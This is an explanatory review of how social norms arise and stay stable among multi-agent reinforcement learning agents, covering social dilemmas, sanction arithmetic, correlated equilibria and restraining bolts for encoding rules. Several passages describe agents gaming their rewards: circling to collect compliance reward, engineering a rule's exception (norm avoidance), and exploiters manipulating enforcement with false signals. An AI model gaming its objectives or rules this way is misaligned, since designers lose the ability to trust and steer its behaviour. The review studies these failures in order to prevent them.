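# Social norms in multi-agent reinforcement learning: methods for building norm-respecting AI agents, and whether the cooperation lasts

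## What is a social norm among learning agents, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error from its own rewards, while the others are learning too. A social norm among these agents is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not permitted. The group upholds it by responding to violations, or members follow it for their own reasons. Researchers study norms in this setting because agents that each learn to do well for themselves often leave every member of the group worse off. Human communities face the same problem in fisheries and irrigation systems, and norms are one way they deal with it.

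In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built a small video-game world called Cleanup, which later work spells Clean Up. Five agents share a river and an orchard. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only while somebody keeps the waste down. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river.

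### How the agents learn

A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing nothing about the river, the orchard or how they are connected. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action such as stepping forward or cleaning, and receives a reward, which is usually zero. A learning algorithm uses this experience to adjust the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. If the agent comes to clean regularly, it does so because cleaning tended to precede apples over many tries.

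The standard model for several such agents is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states (where everyone stands, how many apples hang, how much waste the river holds), a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that turns the current state and everybody's actions into probabilities for the next state, and a separate reward function for each agent. Usually an agent sees only part of the state; in Cleanup it sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. Training pushes the policy of agent i toward the largest expected value of

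V_i = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is the reward of agent i at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the value that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. That already tilts the river example against cleaning, since the orchard pays at once and the river pays later.

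That sum includes only agent i's own apples. The other agents affect it only through what they do to the world, and their behavior keeps changing because they are learning too. Leibo and colleagues let each agent treat the other learner as part of its environment. A habit that earned reward early in training can therefore stop earning it later, even though the river and the orchard work as before, and cooperation that appears at one point in training may not last as training continues.

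### Greed, fear and the river

Game theory first describes the conflict for two agents that each choose once, to cooperate or to defect. Each gets B if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Leibo and colleagues, who write R for B, call the game a social dilemma when B > P, B > S and 2B > T + S, and when agents are tempted to defect by greed (T > B), fear (P > S) or both. The condition 2B > T + S rules out games in which the pair would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Greed and fear distinguish the three classic cases, shown here with Leibo and colleagues' payoffs.

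| Game | B | T | P | S | Greed (T > B) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. In the stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner will too, so its only reason to defect is doubt about the partner. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents. If its partner is sure to defect, an agent does better by cooperating, but each agent would rather defect while the other cooperates.

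For larger groups, Hughes and colleagues compare what one agent earns by cooperating with what it earns by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. In an example with invented numbers, apples grow only if at least three of the five agents clean. Every agent gets 6 from the harvest, and each agent that cleans loses 2.

| Others who clean | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for not cleaning |
|---|---|---|
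| 0 or 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each agent gets 4 if everyone cleans and 0 if nobody does. But an agent loses by starting to clean when fewer than two others are cleaning. This creates the start-up problem, where nobody begins because they expect too few others to join. When three others are cleaning, an agent gains by stopping, which is the free-rider problem. An agent does better by cleaning only when exactly two others clean. So with three cleaners and two idlers, no agent would gain by switching, but the rewards don't determine which three clean.

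In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) take the two terms from the sociologists Marwell and Oliver and place the problems at different times in training. Early on, few agents work consistently at anything, and fear keeps the rest from joining. Once most agents contribute, greed becomes the main problem. The start-up problem can also arise when several ways of cooperating compete. Vinitsky and colleagues built a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow faster the more unequal the two amounts are. Agents that clean both kinds equally get no apples, so willing workers can cancel out one another's work.

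### What self-interested learners do in the test worlds

Invented payoffs show only that cooperation could fail, and measuring how often it does takes experiments in test worlds. In one such world, Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as waste accumulates and stop growing when the waste passes a threshold. Agents can clean the water just in front of them, and they can also hit one another with a punishing beam. In *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of several test worlds, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Clean Up on their individual rewards and found a mean return of 0.

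Agents in Commons Harvest must hold back from eating too many apples, rather than do work as in Clean Up. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Guo and colleagues found that fear dominates in Commons Harvest, whereas Clean Up shows greed. The fear arises because a single defector on the open map can take the last apple from a patch that everyone else was sparing.

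Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, followed a group of agents through training in this world. An agent alone on a small map had learned to harvest sustainably, but the group did not. For about 900 episodes, its members wandered, picked the apples they came across and did well. Then they became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed in every episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

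The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had learned that hitting a rival with their beam removes it from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. This hardly counts as a norm, since the agents fired to get at contested apples, whether or not the target had overharvested. The group also became less peaceful as its income rose.

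An obvious remedy is to pool the rewards and give every agent an equal share. Guo and colleagues tried this in Clean Up, and the mean return rose from 0 to 970. It rose to 1,780 when an apple collected by a neighbour counted for half as much as an agent's own. They suggest that under a fully pooled reward, an agent has trouble telling which of its actions helped and can collect its share without working. Pooling also requires either a designer who controls every agent's reward or agents that reveal theirs. Vinitsky and colleagues list cases where neither condition holds: companies keep reward functions secret, privacy rules forbid sharing them, and human drivers cannot broadcast theirs. Drivers can still honk in disapproval, though, and other agents can learn from the honking.

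Agents that do well in the group they trained with may merely have adapted to each other. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of test worlds, addresses this by testing agents among strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) defines a test scenario as a familiar physical world plus a "background population" of agents that the group under test has never met. DeepMind (2021) launched the suite with 21 worlds and more than 85 scenarios, and Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded it to over 50 worlds and 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*. In one scenario for Clean Up, four of the trained agents are joined by three newcomers that only eat. The four can still prosper if they all clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the newcomers can eat them.

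### What makes a rule a norm

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour, which mark some acts as deserving approval and others disapproval. The evaluations are social because members expect any representative member to share them. Hadfield and Weingast call the institutions that produce these labels classifiers, borrowing the term from machine learning and giving the example of a spam filter, which sorts mail into two kinds. A norm for the river might sort agents that have just eaten into those that then go to clean it and those that stay in the orchard.

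Labels without consequences would leave the river's payoffs unchanged, so the second half of a norm is a response to violations. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) allow this response to be almost anything that makes the act less attractive, including disapproval, a boycott, retaliation, or the violator's own guilt. No police force is necessary. Their model of one seller and two buyers shows why the classification has to be shared. A buyer can punish cheating only by staying away for one period. With a price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a seller who saves between about 4.7 and 6.4 by cheating is deterred only if both buyers stay away. Each buyer has private standards for what counts as cheating, so the two need a common standard to boycott the same conduct at the same time.

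A social norm is easy to confuse with a convention, which selects one of several workable patterns, such as which side of the road to drive on. Once a convention is established, nobody gains by breaking it. Game theorists often model such coordination, when it relies on signals, as a correlated equilibrium. A convention could settle which kind of pollution agents clean, but it would not stop free-riding, because an agent gains by leaving the cleaning to others. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that many actual norms both select a pattern and discourage free-riding.

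A law of the environment is a fact about how the world works that no agent can violate. For example, apples do not grow beside a filthy river.

A hard constraint makes an action impossible. To measure the payoffs in their games, Hughes and colleagues altered Harvest so that some agents could not pick apples where few were left, and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. An agent can still break a norm, however, and may find that doing so earns it more reward, which is why it is uncertain whether norms are stable. Hard constraints avoid this problem, but only if the designer controls the environment and knows in advance which actions to forbid.

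Scholars disagree about how broadly to define a social norm. The review *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, for whom people conform to a social norm on condition that they expect others to conform and believe that others think they ought to. By that standard, an agent with a fixed, built-in dislike of unequal rewards has a social preference rather than a norm, because it would act the same way whatever others did or expected. A broader definition, which also includes behavior that comes from the members' own motives, suits artificial agents better because engineers often build in by hand what a human group would have to teach. But the narrower definition helps identify a weakness of such agents, which is that a fixed preference does not adjust when the group's customs differ.

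### From social laws to deep learning

Computer scientists studied norms long before they had agents that could learn in worlds like these. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz worked on social laws, which are restrictions that a designer writes before the agents run, and on conventions that agents settle among themselves. In 2007, Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau studied norms that emerge as agents learn from repeated encounters. Vinitsky and colleagues describe this tradition as treating norms as equilibria of repeated matrix games, in which an agent chooses among a few actions and has no environment to move through.

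In 2017, Leibo and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to store what an agent has learned, to social dilemmas. They argued that cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, so labelling a single move "cooperate" misses much of it. They trained agents in two games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack. Both games reduce to the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but a change that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other, a difference that no one could have seen from the payoff table alone.

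### Where a norm can enter

The most direct way to give an agent a norm is to build it into the agent's own reward. A designer can subtract a penalty whenever the agent breaks a rule or, as Hughes and colleagues did, whenever it receives more or less reward than its neighbours. The agent then follows the norm even when no one is observing it, but this method works only for agents whose reward the designer controls.

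Sanctions by other agents change what an agent experiences without changing its reward function. If free riders regularly get hit by a beam on their way to the orchard, idling earns them less reward and they learn to do it less. But an agent has to stop collecting apples to punish them, so each agent is better off if another does it.

A norm can also be an agent's belief about what its group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier that predicts, from a public record of sanctions, which behaviour the others would punish. The designer does not have to write the norm down because it comes from the group, but the group may settle on a bad one.

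Reputation lets agents respond to violations they did not see. In models of indirect reciprocity, which Sontuoso reviews, agents decide how to treat a partner based on what others have reported about it. The norm is the assessment rule that determines from these reports whether an agent has good or bad standing. In one of these models, the population divides into gossip groups, each with its own rule, and the more successful rules spread by imitation. Under certain conditions, everyone ends up with a rule that also penalises those who cooperate with agents of bad standing.

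## When is a norm stable among agents that pursue their own reward?

An agent that pursues only its own reward follows a norm as long as breaking it wouldn't increase that reward. Game theorists express this idea with the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect, so a norm of cooperation can't hold unless something changes the game. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, a study of how groups fill necessary but unrewarded roles, distinguishes two ways a norm can help. Sanctions can alter the payoffs so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Alternatively, the game may already have several equilibria, some of them bad, and the norm is public knowledge that lets agents settle on a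 good one.

### How large a punishment has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, two cooperators get B = 3 each, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets T = 4. Suppose that the group catches a defector with probability q and takes F from its reward. Against a cooperating partner, an agent then gets B by cooperating and T − qF on average by defecting, so it does better to cooperate when

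qF > T − B

The norm is stable only if the probability of punishment times its size exceeds the gain from cheating, which here is 1. If the punishment costs the defector 4, the group has to catch more than a quarter of defections. Defecting earns 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 when the group catches 20 per cent, which is more than the 3 from cooperating, but only 2.8 when it catches 30 per cent. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes a norm of this kind as a soft constraint, which agents can break but usually have an interest in following.

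The condition deals only with greed. An agent that expects its partner to defect gets S = 0 by cooperating and P − qF by defecting, so removing fear requires qF > P − S. In this game P − S is also 1, so an expected punishment above 1 removes both motives. In the stag hunt, cooperation needs no punishment once it is established, because T is smaller than B, but an agent that expects its partner to defect would start cooperating only if the expected punishment were above 1.

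Mistakes and delays weaken a sanction. If the group wrongly punishes cooperators with probability e, only the difference between q and e deters defection, and the condition becomes (q − e)F > T − B. Delay weakens a sanction because agents discount later punishments. If a group catches half of all defections and takes 4 each time, the expected punishment is 2, twice what it needs. But if the punishment comes 100 steps late, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 discounts it to 0.73 and defects.

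The probability q also depends on how many agents enforce the norm. Suppose four bystanders each punish a defection 10 per cent of the time, independently, and the defector loses 4 if at least one of them does. Then q is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and the expected punishment is 1.38. With three enforcers it is 1.08, which is still enough to deter defection, but with two it falls to 0.76, which is too little. So one bystander can stop punishing without visibly affecting compliance, and each has a reason to do so if punishing lowers the punisher's own reward.

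### How a shared signal can hold a norm in place

In the game of chicken, a norm can be stable without punishment. Two drivers reach a crossing from different roads. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go, they crash and get 0. Without signals, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one particular driver always stops for the other. In the third, a mixed equilibrium, each driver stops at random half the time, so they crash in a quarter of their encounters and average 2 each.

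Now each driver has a light that only that driver can see. One third of the time both lights are red, one third only the first driver's is, and one third only the second driver's is. The norm is to stop on red and go on green. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop, so going earns 4 and stopping earns 3. A driver who sees red knows only that the other light is equally likely to be red or green. Stopping earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and going earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each averages (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

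A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of play guided by signals, in which no agent gains by being the only one to deviate after seeing its own signal. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one agent's action carries no information about another's. In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis argues that correlated equilibria explain social norms better than Nash equilibria do. His account requires agents to have common priors, the same initial beliefs about how the signals behave, which he attributes to a shared culture. This is a demanding assumption for agents that must first work out which norm is in force. Theorists model that case with a Bayesian normative equilibrium.

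Each driver must see only their own light, because a driver who saw that both were red would go and collect 4 instead of 3. An ordinary traffic light, which always shows red to one road and green to the other, can be visible to both drivers, but they then average only 2.5.

How often both lights can be red depends on the temptation to go. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, writes L for T − B and sets S − P to 1, as in the example. Let s be the share of encounters in which both lights are red, and divide the rest equally between the two drivers. A driver who sees red then believes that the other also has red with probability x = 2s/(1 + s). Going instead of stopping gains L if the other driver stops and loses 1 if the other goes, so the driver obeys when Lx ≤ 1 − x. Substituting for x gives

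s ≤ 1/(1 + 2L)

With L = 1 the limit is exactly one third, which is why the driver in the example was indifferent. In the next table, B stays at 3, the temptation rises, and s equals its limit each time.

| L | T | Largest share of stop-stop signals | Average with private lights | Average with an ordinary light | Average in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1/2 | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
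| 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1/4 | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.80 |

The averages with lights rise down the table only because T rises, which gives more to whoever goes. The advantage of private lights over an ordinary light shrinks from 0.38 to 0.06, because agents will obey fewer signals that tell them both to stop.

Punishments and signals can reinforce each other. Suppose a driver who runs a red light faces an expected fine of 0.5, half of what it would take to make both drivers stop every time by punishment alone. With T = 4, the same calculation allows both lights to be red 60 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent, and the drivers' average payoff is 2.8.

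Signals alone cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent does better by defecting whatever it believes about its partner. They can help with the river described earlier, where apples grow only if at least three of the five agents clean. Suppose a public rota names three cleaners at random each day. If the others follow the rota, a named agent gets 4 by cleaning and 0 by refusing, since only two agents would then clean. An unnamed agent gets 6 by idling and 4 by cleaning. Nobody gains by ignoring the rota, and the average reward is 4.8, compared with 4 if all five cleaned.

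### Which norms survive competition

The drivers so far already knew the norm and expected each other to follow it. In *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (2019), Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay studied how a population could arrive at such a norm without being given one. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania news release, Morsky said that the beliefs are made-up superstitions, "but they become real because everybody actually follows them".

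Puelma Touzel restates their theory for Markov games, treating the signals as the agents' observations of the state. A norm consists of a prescription, which gives the agent's own action for each signal, and a description, which gives the action it expects from the other agent. With two signals and two actions, each part has four possibilities, so there are 16 norms.

Morsky and Akçay classify norms by how their prescriptions relate to their descriptions. A norm is rational if its prescription is a best response to its own description. Morsky and Akçay call any other norm null, and agents discard it and fall back on the best Nash equilibrium. A rational norm is consistent if its prescription is also a best response to itself, so when two agents both follow the norm, neither gains by deviating alone. It is evolutionarily stable if a population that has adopted it returns to it after a small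 share of members switch to something else. Morsky and Akçay proved that every evolutionarily stable norm is consistent.

For example, if the share of stop-stop signals is lowered from a third to a quarter, a driver who sees red strictly prefers to stop (1.8 against 1.6), and four of the 16 norms are rational.

| What the driver does | What it expects of the other | Consistent? | Average if everyone adopts it |
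|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on red, goes on green | The same | yes | 2.63 |
| Goes on red, stops on green | The same | yes | 1.88 |
| Always goes | Always stops | no | 0 |
| Always stops | Always goes | no | 3 |

Puelma Touzel counts twelve rational norms, excluding only those that prescribe always stopping. But that count includes the norm of a driver who expects the other always to go and goes anyway, which the definition rules out. A driver who always goes and one who always stops confirm each other's expectations when they meet, but two drivers of the same kind do not. A norm can also be stable without being good. Reading the lights backwards is consistent and evolutionarily stable, but it gives drivers a lower payoff than the 2 they would average with no lights.

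Which norm wins depends on how agents switch between them. The usual model is replicator dynamics, in which the share x of agents holding a norm changes at the rate

dx/dt = x·(f − f̄)

where f is the average payoff of agents with that norm and f̄ is the average for the whole population. One can read it as imitation, with agents comparing payoffs in pairs and copying whoever does better. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, work through a single step in discrete time. Half the cars at a junction never give way, and half give way to the right. Their payoffs are 0.25 and 0.6, and the average is 0.425. The share that gives way rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59 per cent, and goes on rising in later rounds.

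When Puelma Touzel ran these dynamics on the game of chicken, a population in which everyone always goes was never stable. The mixed equilibrium was stable in principle, but shifting a thousandth of the population was enough to disrupt it. When both lights were often red, nearly every starting mixture ended with drivers obeying the lights. When both were red less often, a sizeable share of starting mixtures ended with drivers going on red and stopping on green, because drivers who go on red crash less often when the lights are rarely both red. A designer who shows two reds less often to make the lights easier to obey therefore also makes the population more likely to settle on the reversed rule.

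### Norms that depend on one another

Real agents face many situations at once, and a norm for one can undermine a norm for another. In *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018) simulated cars at a junction. Their program found the situations that lead to collisions, wrote candidate norms for each, and spread the norms that earned more reward. A car received 1 for moving on safely, 0.7 for stopping safely and 0 for a collision. Over 1,000 runs, the program found 89 situations and took 54 rounds on average to settle. When two cars met at the junction, they ended up giving way to the right in 49 per cent of cases and to the left in 51 per cent. Cars further back learned to stop behind them.

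In another experiment, Morales and colleagues made drivers aggressive on the approach and prudent at the junction. A car that gave way risked being hit from behind, so the population settled on norms under which one of the two cars accelerates through the junction. A give-way norm that is stable when two cars meet alone would have failed here. The payoffs mattered as much as the driving styles. When stopping earned nothing, the evolved norms prevented no collisions, and when stopping earned as much as driving on, every car stopped permanently.

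Morales and colleagues then tested stability by starting 100 runs in which all 100 cars held the evolved norms. In each of 400 rounds, they picked 10 cars and replaced about a tenth of each one's norms at random. Every run ended with the original norms back in place. This is good evidence that the norms survive scattered mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would survive a coordinated change. They say at least half the cars would have to switch to giving way to the left to overturn "give way to the right", and random replacements never produced that. *Modelling social norms* describes how populations in such models tip abruptly from one norm to another, so a norm may look secure until shortly before it is replaced. The cars also had fixed preferences and could not punish each other.

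### Equilibria that learning never reaches

Agents at an equilibrium would stay there, but they may never reach it. Viossat (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium*, shows this with a game that adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. In one version, a win among the first three strategies earns 0.1, a loss earns −1 and a tie earns 0. The fourth strategy earns −0.2 against any of the first three and 0 against itself, and each of the first three earns −0.1 against the fourth. The only correlated equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth strategy.

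If the population is evenly split between rock, paper and scissors, each of them averages −0.3, so the fourth strategy does better and spreads. But when almost everyone plays rock, rock earns about 0 and paper 0.1, while the fourth strategy earns −0.2 and shrinks. The population then moves to paper and on to scissors, and the fourth strategy keeps shrinking at each stage until it dies out. Viossat proved that this happens from a whole region of starting points, under replicator dynamics and many other rules, and that small changes to the payoffs don't prevent it. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) proves a stronger result for Nash equilibria. In some games, replicator dynamics eliminate every strategy of the only Nash equilibrium from almost all starting points.

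Some learning algorithms have guarantees, but these are weaker than they sound. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) considers learners that, in the long run, do at least as well as they would have done by repeating any one fixed action. Their play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, where no agent gains by committing to one action before it sees its signal. An agent may still gain by reacting to the signal. For example, suppose signals always lead two players of rock-paper-scissors to make the same choice, with each choice equally common. Both average 0, and neither would do better by always playing rock. But a player who answered its "rock" signal with paper would win those rounds, gaining a third of a point per round overall.

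Puelma Touzel's model is also far simpler than the river or the orchard. It has two players and trains no neural networks. The players' actions don't affect the next state, and their rewards don't depend on the state. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether cooperation lasts in worlds like Clean Up.

### Four tests of stability

In such experiments, a norm may be stable in one sense but not in another. Four tests cover the main threats to its stability.

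Cooperation should survive when a single agent stops following the norm. An experimenter can test this by freezing the policies of all the other agents and training that one to maximize its own reward. The experimenter then measures how much more it earns than it did by following the norm. Garrido-Merchán calls this gap to a best response exploitability. For the private traffic lights, the gap is 0 when both are red a third of the time. If both were red half the time, a driver who always went would earn 3 per encounter instead of 2.75, so the gap would be 0.25. With trained agents, the measured gap is only a lower limit because training may miss the best way to cheat, so repeating the training from several starting points is worthwhile.

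Cooperation should also survive continued learning, when every agent keeps adjusting to the others. To test this, the experimenter lets training run well past the point where cooperation appears. In Commons Harvest, a short run would have missed the collapse. Reward alone is a poor guide to whether strategies have settled. When Garrido-Merchán simulated rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics, average reward stayed at zero while the strategies cycled. An experimenter should therefore record how often agents clean, break the norm and punish, and measure exploitability again at regular intervals.

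A norm among people outlives the people who began it, and replacing a group's members tests whether the same holds for agents. The experimenter swaps agents out one at a time, either for untrained learners or for agents trained in another group, and lets the newcomers learn. The experimenter then measures how long a newcomer takes to comply and how much cooperation remains once all the original members are gone. Melting Pot's background populations are a ready source of unfamiliar agents. If cooperation falls with each replacement, the original agents had probably adapted to one another without forming a norm that others could learn.

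Finally, cooperation should survive agents that try to exploit the system. Unlike a lone deviator, which breaks the norm and takes whatever punishment follows, an exploiter uses the enforcement to its own advantage, for instance by provoking others into punishing a rival or by sending false signals. The experimenter trains one or more exploiters, gives them time to learn how the others respond, and records what they gain and what the rest of the group loses. Adding exploiters until cooperation collapses shows how many the norm can withstand. The group should keep learning in one version of the test and have its policies frozen in another, since agents that adapt may find a defence or may learn to stop enforcing the norm.

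## How can a written norm be made part of one agent's training?

A designer can build a written norm into an agent's reward by having a program check the agent's behaviour during training and subtract a penalty each time the agent breaks the norm. Unlike a group of bystanders, the program catches every violation it can recognize.

Many norms concern the order of events, which makes compliance harder to check. For example, whether an agent may sit idle in the orchard can depend on what it did a hundred steps earlier. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for such rules, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. In one example, a robot at a party must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors, but it has no information about guests' ages or what they have already received. A separate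 component, the restraining bolt, has this information. It gives the robot an extra reward for satisfying the rule and a signal of its progress. The paper shows that, under general conditions, an ordinary learning algorithm can then learn to follow the rule as closely as possible, without anyone having to model how the robot's observations relate to the bolt's.

### From a sentence to a penalty

Suppose the river world had a bell that rings from time to time, and a norm that an agent that picks an apple must clean the river before the next bell. A designer can state this in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a formal language for sequences of events that come to an end, such as a training episode. It adds a few expressions of time to "and", "or" and "not": a statement can hold at the next step, eventually, always, or until another becomes true. An agent breaks the norm when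 this formula becomes true:

eventually (picks and ((not cleans) until bell))

That is, at some step the agent picks an apple and then does not clean until the bell rings. "Picks", "cleans" and "bell" are labels, and a labelling function determines from the state of the world which of them are true at each step.

A standard algorithm converts the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur.

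| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Agent picks an apple, no bell | Duty to clean |
| No duty | Agent picks an apple as the bell rings | Violation |
| Duty to clean | Agent cleans, no bell | No duty |
| Duty to clean | Bell rings | Violation |

The second row covers a case that the English sentence leaves open. A designer who wants to give that agent until the following bell has to change the formula.

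The designer then adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. An agent that sees only the orchard can't tell whether it still has to clean, so it can't learn to act differently in the two cases. With the extra observation, everything that determines the next penalty is part of the current state, and standard learning algorithms work as usual. At each step the agent receives

R′ = R − (r₁ + r₂ + …)

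where R is its ordinary reward and the sum contains the penalty of each norm whose automaton has just reached its violation state.

After a violation, the automaton goes back to "no duty". Without this reset, an agent that had broken the norm once would face no further penalty for breaking it again. Since the agent never stays in the violation state, one norm only doubles the number of situations it can face. But ten such norms multiply the original number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so adding norms soon rules out methods that store a value for every situation in a table.

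Because the agent is penalized only when the bell rings, the penalty has to be large enough to make up for discounting. If the agent gains a reward of 2 by skipping the river and the bell rings 20 steps later, the penalty must be at least 2.45 at a discount factor of 0.99.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

The original bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a formula, which can go wrong when the formula expresses a norm. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two researchers at TU Wien, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are waiting at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this rule whenever no pedestrians are waiting. If it earns a reward at every such step, it can do well by lingering on an empty road and never reaching its destination.

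Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, proved that sometimes no size of reward works. In their example, a merchant gets a reward of 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack, and it can fight its way out or keep trying to escape. Escape always fails, and after 15 attempts the merchant loses 50. The next table gives the value of three policies at a discount factor of 0.9, first without the norm and then with a reward or penalty of size r.

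| What the merchant does | Value without the norm | Added by a reward for each compliant step | Added by a penalty for each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wood and sells ore | 75.4 | 6.51r | 0 |
| Cuts wood and sells both | 143.0 | 5.86r | −0.66r |
| Stays with the bandits | −10.3 | 7.94r | 0 |

With rewards, the merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.1 and sets off for the market only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r achieves both. At r = 80, obeying the norm and doing the job is the worst of the three options. In larger versions of this world, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents go round in circles to collect more reward. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

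With penalties, the lower limit is still 103.1, but there is no upper limit because the merchant gains nothing by waiting. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. Their normative restraining bolts describe violations and penalise each one. This follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction.

### Deadlines, exceptions and duties after a violation

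The same few expressions cover most everyday kinds of norm. All the examples below except the lamp come from the merchant's world.

| Kind of norm | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stay out of dangerous areas | eventually (danger) |
| Obligation with a deadline | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | eventually (home and ((not market) until sunset)) |
| Obligation to keep something up | Keep the lamp lit from dusk to dawn | eventually (dusk and ((not dawn) until (not lit))) |
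| Duty after a violation | If bandits attack in a dangerous area, hand over the goods | eventually (danger and attacked and (not unload)) |

The lamp norm needs a different reset, because an agent that lets the lamp go out at midnight still has to light it again. After a violation, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before, where the duty is still in force. With a penalty of 50 for breaking the deadline norm, the merchant learned to take a shorter, less profitable route that reached the market by sunset.

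A permission makes an exception to a prohibition by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. When Neufeld and colleagues gave a merchant agent a penalty of 100 for cutting wood and a reward of 100 for cutting wood while carrying none, the agent cut wood exactly once.

An agent can also use a norm's exceptions to get around it. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In one version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, but may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player benefits from walking up to orange ghosts and eating them. Penalising violations doesn't prevent this, because the agent never commits one. Alcaraz proposes also tracking whether the agent caused the exception to apply,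 and whether it could have reached its goal without doing so.

Duties that arise after a violation are a classic difficulty in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In AIhub's example, a driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind comes closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. If a designer joins the two rules in one formula, breaking the first makes the whole formula false, and the second has no effect. Giving each rule its own penalty avoids this. Neufeld and colleagues set the merchant's penalty at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there, and forced it to travel through one such area. It handed over its goods, then went around a second dangerous area, although going through would have brought it more resources.

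### When norms conflict

Sometimes an agent cannot obey all its norms. On the merchant's map, every route to the market crosses a dangerous area, so the merchant must either enter one or miss the sunset deadline. The designer must decide which norm matters more and find penalties that make the agent obey it, which took trial and error in the 2024 experiments.

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, published a year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculated the penalties from a ranking of the norms. Their ordered restraining bolts treat each norm as a separate objective with its own count of violations. An algorithm finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties. From these, it selects the policies that violate the top norm least, then those among them that violate the second norm least, and so on down the ranking. Linear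 programming then finds the smallest penalties that make the selected policy best for the agent.

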